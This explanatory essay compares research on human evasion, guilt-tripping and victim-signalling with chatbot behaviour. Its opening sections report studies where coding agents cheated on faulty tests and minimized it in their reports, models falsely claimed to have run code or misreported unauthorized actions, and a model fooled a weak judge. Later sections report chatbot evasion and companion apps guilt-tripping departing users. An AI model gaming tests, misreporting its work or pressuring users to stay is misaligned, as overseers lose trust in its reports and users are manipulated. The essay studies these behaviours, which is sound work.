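To measure how often a model falsely denies misleading someone, a researcher has to ask the same question many times. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks a model whether its last response stated anything false or left out key facts. A model judge then sorts the replies into confessions, denials, and others. A denial is false only if the earlier response was misleading, so the method works best where the researchers already know the facts.

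The newest detailed results concern what agents volunteer before anyone accuses them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would be accepted when every test passed. They counted it as cheating if an agent edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one.

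Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. In 97% of those cases, the agent recognized the contradiction in its reasoning, but it explained the contradiction clearly in only 30% of the final reports.

| Model | Cheated (of 120) | Explained the conflict clearly | Described the code as following the specification |
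|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 64 |

Many of the remaining reports mentioned the special case in words that made it sound proper. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that gave the boiling point of water as 210°F instead of 212°F, and its report called this the test suite's "calibration expectation". This is a good example of minimization because it mentions the act but hides what was wrong with it. Two language models coded the reports and agreed well on how much each report disclosed (kappa = .77), but no person checked that part of the coding.

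Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the models cheated in 280 further attempts, and they reported the conflict in 279. The models that had not reported the problem before were therefore able to do so, though by then they had no cheating of their own to admit.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess when a system message asked it to. When a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and then confessed that the counts were wrong. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* notes that the trained model confessed much more often than the default one.

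In OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That percentage includes tests in which the model had nothing to confess. If it broke instructions in a fifth of the tests, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its breaches. The tests used a formal request for a report, so they don't show how the model would answer an annoyed user who asks what went wrong.

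### Why a model might defend an error

One explanation is that the model had no record of what it did. The software that ran o3 discarded its reasoning after each answer, as Transluce pointed out, so when the user asked where the prime had come from, the model had access only to the finished reply. Its explanation was therefore a guess, and a copying mistake would be a reasonable guess if a person had given the answer. People have a milder version of this problem. *An Adventure That Went Wrong*, a study of convicted offenders' own explanations, cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often can't observe the causes of their behaviour and offer a plausible theory instead.

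This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because supplying the record does not always fix the problem. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that some agents gave false reports about unauthorized actions almost as often when they had the true activity log as when they did not. Ozer and Nti's agents wrote their misleading reports soon after recognizing the contradiction, as their own reasoning showed. Halstead and Westover describe a similar pattern in the smaller model o3-mini. When told to execute a piece of code exactly as written, which it could not do, it sometimes claimed to have done so, although its reasoning showed that it had not.

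A second explanation is that the models imitate human programmers, who have laptops, make copying mistakes, lose their work when they close a program, and mention all of this online. In another part of their study, Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to the seven models and asked which option they would choose. Answering as themselves, the models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut once in 700 answers. When the researchers told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose one 64 times in 700. Those answers averaged 3.2 techniques of neutralization each, compared with 0.02 in the honest answers.

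The size of that difference means little, since someone who turns down a shortcut has nothing to excuse. The excuses are more informative. DeepSeek's model wrote that a day's delay for another team "seems minor compared to my own survival", as a frightened employee in a film might, but the researchers had asked it to play one. The result shows that models can produce the standard human excuses on request. It doesn't show whether imitation is why they defend their mistakes when nobody has asked them to act human.

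The third explanation is that training rewards answers for seeming right. If the people or programs that score answers can't tell whether the model ran the code, a confident claim that it did will score better than an admission that it couldn't. OpenAI's researchers tested a version of this by training a model with a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the judge's scores for the main answers rose while the answers' true quality fell. The confessions became more accurate, because the model earned a separate reward for them and lost nothing by admitting it had fooled the judge. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he stole.

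This is fairly strong evidence that rewards affect whether a model admits a fault, but weaker evidence that the model was aware of the fault when it answered. A model can discover that a sentence has 14 words by counting them afterward, as could someone who hadn't written it. OpenAI also reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

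All three explanations can apply to one reply. A model with no record of its working has to invent something, it draws on human writing for what to invent, and it has been trained towards whatever sounds most competent. Researchers could still partly separate the explanations. They could show the chatbot that gave the wrong expenses total its own working, including the receipt it skipped. If it then admits the omission, the missing record was probably the main cause. If it blames a fault in a nonexistent spreadsheet, they could put the same complaint to an earlier version of the model, from before training on human preferences. Imitation should produce such excuses in both versions, but excuses learned from the rewards should be much more common in the later one.

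## Diversion and evasion

Instead of denying a fault or making excuses for it, a person can try to avoid the question. Simon lists three ways to do this: changing the subject (diversion), giving a vague or irrelevant answer (evasion), and acting as if nobody had asked (selective inattention).

Suppose Carla asks her flatmate Ben whether he has paid the electricity bill.

| What Ben does | What it is |
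|---|---|
| Tells her that the neighbours are moving out | Diversion |
| Says he has been on top of most things this month | Evasion |
| Goes on reading as if she hadn't spoken | Selective inattention |
| Says he doesn't want to talk about money tonight | Open refusal |
| Says he can't remember and will check | Ignorance |
| Says he only deals with the rent and she should ask Dev | A stated limit |

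In the last three cases, Carla knows she didn't get an answer and can look for one elsewhere. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) distinguishes evasion from openly opting out on this basis. Both withhold the information, but after an evasive reply it isn't obvious that the answer is missing.

An open reply can still be dishonest, because Ben may remember that he didn't pay. Bakadesuyo lists a great memory that fails when convenient as a sign of manipulation. The first three responses can be innocent, since Ben may not have heard her or may think that "most things" obviously includes the bill.

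### When every direct answer is costly

Psychologists have tested evasion, which they usually call equivocation, much more thoroughly than most of Simon's tactics. Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argued that people equivocate when they have to answer a question and every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. Peter Bull's *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003) gives the example of a friend who hands you a highly unsuitable gift and asks whether you like it. You can lie, hurt your friend with the truth, or equivocate by saying that you appreciate the thought.

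According to the theory, a message is equivocal if it is not the speaker's own opinion, is unclear, is not addressed to the person who asked, or does not answer the question. Bavelas, Black and colleagues (1986), in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, report 19 earlier experiments in which they randomly assigned people to situations with or without such a conflict. The conflict produced equivocation in every experiment.

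In one of these experiments, students imagined that they were Members of Parliament and that a reporter had asked which of two highway routes they preferred. Some students learned that both routes had drawbacks and that voters were evenly split, and they wrote vague telegrams that didn't answer the question. Others learned that one route was clearly better and more popular, and they answered clearly. All of them had time to choose their words, so time pressure can't explain the vagueness.

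The researchers then tested real politicians at the Liberal Party of Canada's leadership convention in 1984. An interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the front-runner. Turner's supporters could say yes. Supporters of his rival Jean Chrétien had to be disloyal either to their party or to their candidate. Judges rated the Chrétien supporters' replies as more equivocal overall, and these delegates took longer to begin speaking (1.80 seconds on average, against 0.75).

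The convention study is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments. Delegates had chosen their own candidate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers interviewed 38 delegates but analysed only 12 replies, partly because of mistakes in the interviews and partly to match the groups by sex and first language. Bavelas and colleagues argue that the small sample makes the test more conservative. It makes a real effect easier to miss, but it doesn't make a false positive less likely.

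Oddly, the judges gave the highest score for equivocation to the only delegate who said outright that the party couldn't win under Turner, and who then explained why at length. Without that reply, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 1.96 to about 1.45, so the finding doesn't depend on this one delegate. But a long explanation seems to count as a kind of evasion on this scale.

Listeners sometimes prefer equivocation too. Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012) describes two experiments by Susan Kline and colleagues on how organisations communicate. People considered equivocal messages appropriate when every direct answer would have had bad consequences, and direct messages more appropriate otherwise.

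### Non-replies in political interviews

Politicians have many reasons to equivocate, including the adversarial style of modern journalism. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes this pressure and also shows that evasion can be coached. During a commercial break, a media adviser told Bill Clinton's running mate, "Don't be afraid to turn their questions."

In 1993 Bull and Kate Mayer published a typology of non-replies, meaning responses that give none of the information requested. Bull and others have kept extending it. The article in The Psychologist mentions at least 35 forms, and Bull, in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders*, later counted 43. The forms include attacking the interviewer, ignoring the question, attacking it, and taking it too literally. Bott quotes a politician who, when asked whether Brixton's rooming houses and Downing Street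 were really so far apart, replied that they were about four miles apart as the crow flies.

The typology also includes apologising and openly declining to answer. A politician with a low reply rate (the share of questions answered directly) is therefore not necessarily evasive in the sense of hiding that they haven't answered.

In 33 televised interviews with British party leaders, Bull found a reply rate of 46%. Three famous interviewees who weren't politicians, including Princess Diana and Monica Lewinsky, averaged 79%. The 2001 general election allows a more useful comparison, because voters and professional interviewers questioned the same party leaders in the same programmes.

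| Who asked | Questions where every direct answer was costly | Questions that got a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewers | 58% | 47% |
| Members of the public | 19% | 73% |

An exchange with Tony Blair illustrates the difference. A voter asked why the railways were worse than ever after four years of his government, and Blair could blame long underinvestment. The interviewer David Dimbleby then asked whether he was ashamed of British railways. A yes would have damaged his party and a no would have sounded absurd, so Blair said he was not proud of them.

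These figures fit Bavelas's theory well, but they have another possible explanation. Snubbing a voter on television looks worse than snubbing a journalist, so the leaders may have tried harder to answer the public whatever the question. The journalists' questions provide better evidence, because the leaders equivocated mainly on those that were damaging to answer directly (a correlation of .76). But this evidence depends on coders judging each question without being influenced by the reply, and a question may well seem more unfair to someone who has watched a politician struggle with it.

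### Situation or character

Simon attributes evasion to a person's character and Bavelas attributes it to the question, so their theories predict different things when the question changes. If Ben is evasive by character, he should also be vague about who ate the yoghurt and what time he'll be home. If the question made him evasive, he should answer those questions directly, and Carla might do better to ask how they can get the bill paid by Friday. Bavelas's theory also predicts that even a scrupulously honest flatmate would often be vague if she had to choose between the same two bad answers.

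Bavelas and colleagues thought the students' replies to the highway question seemed indistinguishable from those of real politicians, which supports the situational view. Character still has some influence. *You're important, Jeremy, but not that important* (Waddle and Bull, 2020) studied replies in which party leaders made a personal remark to the interviewer instead of answering, and attributed these remarks more to each politician's style than to position. *Can't answer?* (Bull and Strawson) found that Theresa May answered just 11% of Jeremy Corbyn's questions in Parliament and mostly ignored or modified the rest. An opposition leader's questions are rarely easy to answer, so the 11% is weak evidence about her character, but her preference for these covert methods may be stronger evidence.

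Bavelas's theory is good at predicting when people will equivocate, but it doesn't excuse them or provide a way to judge when they are wrong to. It applies both to the person with the unwanted gift, who is protecting a friend, and to a man whose wife asks whether he is having an affair. The man also has only bad answers to choose from, but he created the situation himself and is equivocating to protect himself.

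### When listeners notice a dodge

An evasive answer succeeds only if the listener doesn't notice the evasion. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) played people a mock political debate in which a speaker gave the same answer about universal health care to different questions. Some listeners heard a question about health care, and others heard one about illegal drugs. Afterwards, they chose from four options the question the speaker had been asked.

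| Study | Recalled the question after a real answer | Recalled it after a dodge |
|---|---|---|
| First study, listeners with no special instructions | 88% | 39% |
| Second study, audio only | 82% | 54% |
| Third study | 84% | 67% |
| Fourth study, question not on screen | 85% | 39% |

Listeners' recall of the dodged question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. In the first study, 69% recalled it when told to watch for whether the speakers answered, but only 25% did when told to consider whether they liked the speakers. In the fourth study, keeping the question on the screen raised recall from 39% to 88%.

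The dodge worked less well when the question and answer were on very different topics. In the second study, some listeners heard the health care answer after a question about the War on Terror, and 70% of them recalled that question. They also rated the speaker lower than other listeners did. In the third study, a fluent answer to the wrong question received higher ratings than a halting answer to the right one (3.24 against 2.78 on a six-point scale).

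These experiments are good evidence that people can miss a dodge, but they are not good evidence of how often people do. The first, third and fourth studies used the same video of the dodge, yet recall varied from 39% to 67%. A listener may also notice a dodge when it happens and forget the question a few minutes later. The listeners were onlookers, who had less reason to care about the answer than the person who asked.

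### Labelling evasive answers

Computer scientists have tried to label evasion on a larger scale. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, collected 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with four American presidents. They judged only how clearly each answer gave the requested information, not what the speaker intended.

Three trained coders labelled 317 of the same pairs. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two coders) was 0.64 when they sorted answers into clear replies, open non-replies and ambivalent replies, and 0.48 when they used nine finer categories. The coders almost never confused a clear reply with an open non-reply (0.97), but they often disagreed about whether an answer was explicit or general (0.58).

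Two of the fine-grained categories resemble Simon's tactics. "Dodging" means ignoring the question, as when someone asks whether you like her new dress and you say that you are both late. Simon could call this either diversion or selective inattention. "Deflection" means starting on the topic and then making a different point. Dodging and deflection together account for 1,085 answers, compared with 1,051 explicit answers and 356 open non-replies.

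An ambivalent answer isn't always evasive. If you ask who took your chocolates and someone says that the children were in your room this morning, you probably have your answer. Coders also need to know the subject being discussed. Thomas and colleagues imagine someone who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. A coder who doesn't know that Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve would label this a dodge.

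The data were used in a competition in 2026. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a system that came eighth of 40 teams at sorting answers into the three broad classes. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of each class's answers the system finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. It mostly confused ambivalent answers with clear ones, as the human coders had. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the scoring was lenient, because a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's.

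### Four deflections by chatbots

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe an earlier assistant that often refused controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to its training, in which human raters had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They trained a new model to explain its objections instead.

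Ratings can thus create something like Bavelas's conflict. If raters mark down frank answers as dangerous and refusals as unhelpful, a vague reply may score best. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and it replies that medicines affect everyone differently and that caution is always wise. The reply protects the developer from blame for bad advice and might protect a user who would misunderstand a fuller answer. But it doesn't tell her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, which a pharmacist would have mentioned.

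"Evasion" describes this reply well, because it sounds like advice and contains almost none. If the chatbot had said it doesn't advise on combining medicines and suggested she ask a pharmacist, it would have stated a limit. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers to some risky questions, and to explain why when it refuses. A high-level answer can be a sensible compromise, but only if the user can tell that it leaves something out.

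Recent measurements often combine evasion with refusal. SpeechMap, launched by an anonymous developer in 2025, uses an AI model to sort replies to controversial requests into full answers, evasive answers and refusals. Models fully answered 71.3% of the requests on average, and xAI's Grok 3 fully answered 96.2%. The remaining replies include open refusals as well as evasive answers, so these figures don't measure how often models were evasive.

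In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot often answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre with a scripted change of topic: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Reporters saw the app begin to answer some sensitive questions, then delete the text and show this line instead. A filter outside the model probably made the replacement. Training also contributed to the evasion, since copies of the model run on other computers without the filter avoided some of the same subjects.

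This reply served the company, which has to obey Chinese rules on what chatbots may say, and the government that made those rules. "Diversion" fits the reply's second sentence, but the first openly declines to answer, so the user knows to look elsewhere. The reason it gives is misleading, because "beyond my current scope" suggests that the chatbot can't answer, when it may have just written half an answer.

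In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them, and OpenAI's models refused under 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. A short answer that leaves out a massacre is closer to evasion than a refusal is, because the omission is harder to detect.

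The third deflection is to answer an easier question. The user whose expenses came out $180 too low might ask whether the totals for earlier months are wrong too, and the chatbot might reply with a clear guide to checking a total. It can write that guide even if it can't see the earlier conversations. In that case, an honest reply would say that it can't see them and ask her to paste them in.

Ratings could also encourage this habit. If raters resemble Rogers and Norton's listeners, they will prefer a fluent guide to an awkward admission of ignorance, and training will teach the model to dodge even though nobody wanted it to. But raters normally have the question in front of them, which greatly helped the listeners notice a dodge. Users can also see their question, unless they are talking to the chatbot aloud or its reply is long enough to push the question off the screen.

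"Evasion" is a fair description of the guide, because the chatbot gives it in place of an answer without saying so. The guide benefits the developer if the user never discovers more errors, but if she does, she may be no happier with the product. She can learn more by repeating the question and asking for a yes, a no or "I can't tell". If the chatbot then says that it can't see the earlier months, the guide had hidden the chatbot's ignorance.

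In the fourth case, Replika asked a user how they were feeling. The user said they felt awful because their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Zhang and colleagues, who paraphrase the exchange to protect the user's privacy, report that the reply made the user very angry. They don't say what caused the reply, but Replika may have lost track of the conversation or picked a stock remark about the day of the week.

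This reply doesn't seem to have served anyone. Replika had no fault to hide, and an angry user is bad for the company that sells it. The user hadn't asked a question, so there was nothing to evade. The reply did change the subject, but Simon uses "diversion" to mean keeping attention off one's own behaviour, and nobody was discussing Replika's. It looks most like selective inattention, though that would require Replika to have registered the bullying and ignored it. In another exchange, a user wanted to talk about their feelings and Replika refused unkindly but openly, saying that it would rather not.

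### What users notice

The labels also matter less if users can't recognise the behaviour. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, posted in September 2025, Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant saw 11 pairs of replies, with one manipulative and one neutral reply in each pair, and said whether anything in them felt manipulative or deceptive.

One of the study's five categories of manipulation is "transparency and accountability obfuscation". Shi and colleagues use it for replies that hide where information came from or how the chatbot reached a conclusion, whereas CogManip used "obfuscation" partly for avoiding a clear answer. In one scenario, the chatbot summarised a paywalled article, and in another it gave academic references that it had probably made up.

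Of the 34 participants, 15 saw a problem with the paywalled article, the lowest figure for any scenario, while 31 noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Some who recognised the problem with the article still didn't mind the hidden source, and one said it might be bad for society but he preferred the fuller summary.

The study's overall recognition rate is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that they recognised it in about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios on average (68%). The higher figure may include cases in which participants recognised the manipulation only after the interviewer had explained it. Both figures are probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, where few people can compare a chatbot's reply with a neutral version.

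None of the scenarios tested a dodged question, but the made-up references are similar, since a user who tries to check them can't find the sources. One participant had tried to check ChatGPT's references and said that it would name a wrong article when asked which one it meant. Thirteen participants blamed the model for the made-up references, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company and eight blamed the model. Participants may have found it easier to imagine someone at a company deciding to fake a licence than to make up references.

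## Guilt-tripping, shaming and playing the victim

A person can also respond to an awkward question by making the questioner feel bad for asking it. Guilt-tripping, shaming and playing the victim can all do this, and people use them to get favours as well as to escape blame.

According to Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt*, a guilty person judges something she did, while an ashamed person judges herself. Someone who feels guilty can make up for the act by apologising or paying for the damage. But there is no obvious way to make up for being a bad person, so shame tends to make people withdraw.

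Guilt-tripping means making someone feel guilty to influence them, and shaming means making them feel inadequate as a person. Playing the victim means claiming to have been harmed to win sympathy or draw attention away from one's own conduct. It includes reversing victim and offender, in which someone who has harmed another person claims to be the one who was harmed.

All three have honest counterparts. Suppose Ruth visits her father in hospital every evening, and her brother Sam promised to come on Sunday but didn't.

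| Honest | Tactic |
|---|---|
| Fair moral appeal: "Dad waited for you on Sunday" | Guilt trip: "Dad gave up everything for you, and this is his thanks" |
| Fair criticism: "You promised to come and you didn't" | Shaming: "You've been useless all your life" |
| Sincere complaint: "I'm exhausted", when she asks Sam to take over on Tuesdays | Playing the victim: "I'm exhausted", when Sam asks why she sold Dad's car |

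The moral appeal is about something Sam did, and he can put it right by going on Monday. The guilt trip implies that he owes his father so much that no number of visits would be enough. His father may really have given up a great deal, so we can't identify guilt trips by looking for false statements.

The last row is harder, because Ruth says the same true thing both times. It becomes a tactic when she uses it to avoid the question about the car. But if she sold the car because she was too tired to deal with the insurance, "I'm exhausted" is the start of an honest answer.

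Some guilt trips are for the other person's good. Miceli's *How to make someone feel guilty* (1992) describes inducing guilt as a particularly effective way of exercising power over others. It distinguishes aggressive strategies from "adoptive" ones, which are roughly those that serve the other person's interests. A mother who makes her son feel guilty about driving home drunk is using her power over him, but few people would object. Miceli also distinguishes communicative from non-communicative strategies. Ruth could make Sam feel guilty without speaking, by ironing their father's pyjamas in front of him.

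### How people make each other feel guilty

*Making People Feel Guilty in Conversations* (Vangelisti, Daly and Rudnick, 1991), the best-known study of guilt trips in conversation, identified 12 ways to make someone feel guilty. The most common were reminding them of what they owe the relationship, listing one's sacrifices for them, reminding them of the duties of their role, comparing them with someone else, and questioning them. People made others feel guilty mainly to persuade them.

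This list describes how people induce guilt but doesn't separate fair appeals from unfair ones. "You're his son," for example, reminds Sam of his role and could go in either column of the table.

People were more likely to use guilt in closer relationships. They also believed that others used it more than they did, which can't be true of people in general. The Finnish girls who reported each other's indirect aggression but not their own showed a similar bias. Vangelisti and colleagues later developed a short questionnaire about how much people use guilt, how easily they do it and how susceptible they are to it. Many people probably score too low on the first two because they underestimate their own use of guilt.

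In a 1994 review, the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued that guilt is linked to closeness because it happens between people as much as inside them, and is strongest where people expect to care about each other's welfare. Guilt moves people to treat their partners well and to even out unfair arrangements. It also lets the less powerful partner get their way. For example, a grandmother who can't drive has no way to make her family visit, but she can make them feel guilty by mentioning how quiet the house has been. This fits Simon's account of small children who appeal to a parent's sympathy because they can't win an open fight.

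In a 1995 study, the same three psychologists collected people's own stories about guilt. People who had been guilt-tripped often mentioned resenting it, while those who had guilt-tripped someone else rarely mentioned any resentment. If the grandmother's family come on Sunday, she sees that her remark worked and may never learn whether they resented it.

Guilt can nevertheless repair a relationship, since it leads people to make amends, though the effect may depend on how they express it. *The Impact of Guilt on Interpersonal Relationships* asked both parties to an incident what had happened. People who felt guilty spoke more about both wanting to put things right and what they had done wrong. The study's hypothesis was that talking about putting things right helps the relationship with the person they hurt, while talking about what they did wrong damages it.

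Experiments confirm that guilt makes people more likely to do what someone asks. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of .26 between guilt and compliance. In a group where half the people feel guilty and half agree to a request, that correlation means 63% of the guilty people agree, compared with 37% of the others.

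Messages designed to make people feel guilty, such as charity advertisements, work less well. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* reports that stronger appeals produced more guilt, but the amount of guilt didn't predict how well an appeal worked. A later analysis by Wei Peng and colleagues found only a small persuasive effect overall. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* reports that appeals worked better when they drew on a general desire to improve society than when they held people responsible for a particular problem.

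One explanation is that people resist a guilt trip when they recognise it. In a typical compliance experiment, researchers lead a participant to believe she has broken a machine, and then somebody asks her for a favour. Nobody tells her she ought to feel guilty. The attempt to induce guilt is much more obvious in an advertisement.

Another explanation is that advertisements come from strangers. *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000) describes guilt as suited to exploitation partly because the people who matter to us can arouse it. An obvious guilt trip from one's mother should fail if recognizing the tactic protects people, but succeed if closeness matters more. The averages from advertisements can't show which explanation is right.

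### Feeling like a victim and claiming to be one

Judging by the Indirect Aggression Scales, people who guilt-trip others also tend to pretend to be hurt. But a person can wrongly claim to be a victim and sincerely believe it.

Gabay, Hameiri and colleagues (2020), in *The Tendency for Interpersonal Victimhood*, studied people who have a lasting feeling of being a victim across many kinds of relationships. The tendency has four parts: a need for others to recognise one's suffering, a belief in one's own moral superiority, a lack of empathy, and a habit of dwelling on past offences. The researchers think it can develop without serious mistreatment, and that people who have suffered badly don't necessarily develop it.

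They measured it in Israeli adults with a 22-item questionnaire. Scores taken three weeks apart correlated at .77, so the tendency is fairly stable. High scorers were more anxious about rejection in close relationships and more likely to agree that they were entitled to hurt people who had hurt them.

In one study, participants imagined dividing up the tasks for a family holiday and rated how likely they were to end up doing everything themselves. People with high scores rated this sort of treatment as more likely (a correlation of about .3 across 11 situations). This is weak evidence that their view is distorted, because some of their families may really leave them all the work.

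Another study avoids most of this problem. Gabay and colleagues gave 161 people stories in which a sibling, friend, colleague or manager offended them, and randomly assigned them to mild or severe offences. High scorers expected to feel more hurt and to stay hurt longer, whether the offence was mild or severe. High and low scorers read the same stories, so different treatment can't explain the result, although people may not know how they would really react.

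High scorers also wanted revenge more, but the strength of the link is unclear. The correlation was .28 when people thought about their own relationships and .68 in a smaller study about a lawyer whose boss criticises her work.

A woman with a high score might therefore tell her husband that he has humiliated her when he only interrupted her. Simon might call this playing the victim. But if she believes he humiliated her, she isn't claiming an injury to win sympathy, and calling her manipulative will probably confirm her view that people treat her badly.

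*Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok, Qian and colleagues, 2020) studies claims of victimhood rather than the feeling of being a victim. It defines victim signalling as publicly and intentionally expressing one's suffering or disadvantages, whether or not the claim is true. In a sample of 300 Americans, 34% admitted that they had at some point pretended to be hurt or harmed to get something they wanted, as did 24% of 1,509 Canadians. More than 70% in each group knew someone else who had. A single incident in childhood would count, so these figures don't show that a quarter of adults habitually play the victim.

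Claims of suffering do bring help. In one experiment, participants read a crowdfunding appeal from a young woman who wanted $6,000 to finish training as a hairdresser. Their average willingness to donate was 2.45 on a seven-point scale. When she added that she had grown up with an addicted mother and had left an abusive partner, it rose to 3.97. People may have wanted to help someone who had been through more, which is a good reason to donate, but someone who invents such a past would benefit from the same response.

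Ok and colleagues also found that people who often signal both victimhood and virtue score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The link remained after the researchers allowed for characteristics such as ethnicity and disability that make real mistreatment more likely. Frequent signallers were also more willing to lie to earn a bonus. Bates, Grant and colleagues directly replicated key parts of this work in *Virtuous victimhood as a Dark Triad resource transfer strategy*. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations* reports that the link held for narcissism and Machiavellianism among 750 people in the United Kingdom.

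Even if manipulative people complain more often than others, most complaints may still come from people with something to complain about. Observers nonetheless seem to infer that people who complain are manipulative. *The reputational consequences of victim signaling*, published in November 2025, combined four studies with 1,430 participants in total. Observers judged people who spoke publicly about their suffering more negatively than people who faced similar circumstances and kept quiet, and rated them higher on dark traits. Speaking publicly may therefore bring a false victim money from strangers but damage her reputation, and it may damage a real victim's reputation just as much.

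### Pleas to stay in companion apps

An obvious time for a companion app to guilt-trip a user is when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, users did so 12% to 23% of the time, and more often after long chats.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers labeled 200 replies from each app and agreed almost perfectly. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in the sixth app, Flourish, which its maker sells as a wellness aid.

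De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six categories:

- *Premature exit* suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- *Fear of missing out* holds out something worth staying for.
- *Emotional neglect* implies that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes.
- *Emotional pressure to respond* demands an answer.
- *Ignoring the user's intent to exit* carries on as if there had been no goodbye.
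- *Physical or coercive restraint* describes holding the user back.

Premature exit was the most common category, accounting for about a third of the manipulative replies, but it is also the one whose replies are most doubtful as manipulation. A host may say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness when a guest gets up after ten minutes, and the simulated users were leaving after four messages. Without this category, the average would fall from 37.4% to about a quarter.

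Emotional neglect is the category closest to guilt-tripping and playing the victim. It made up 21% of the manipulative replies and followed about 8% of all farewells in the five apps. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. Some of these pleas may therefore be part of a story, and a user who chose to talk to a lovesick character may want to hear them.

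To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then chose a farewell message. The software answered with one of six fixed replies, picked at random. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the ordinary goodbye reworded to be more neutral, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

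| Reply to the goodbye | Later messages | Later seconds | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
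| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The needy plea was the least effective, and only the reply that described grabbing the user's arm made people more eager to stop using the app. Participants who discussed the experiment on Reddit resented the manipulation, as the people in Baumeister's study did, and called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny".

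The plea doesn't seem to have worked through guilt. After the chat, participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and pleased they had felt when the reply arrived. De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether each feeling helped explain why the replies led to more chatting. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", but after the needy plea it made people leave sooner.

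The result for anger is less certain than it looks, because people rated their feelings after the chat. Someone who had spent two minutes telling a chatbot to back off might remember being angrier than she was when the reply arrived.

Participants may have written back more out of politeness than out of guilt or anger. For each type of manipulative reply, the researchers read 50 conversations in which the participant had written back. After the needy plea, 54% of these participants answered politely, 21% reacted negatively and 2% carried on out of curiosity. Across all five types, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so the average of 0.93 messages could consist largely of second goodbyes. One participant reassured the chatbot through several more pleas and told it to take care of itself too.

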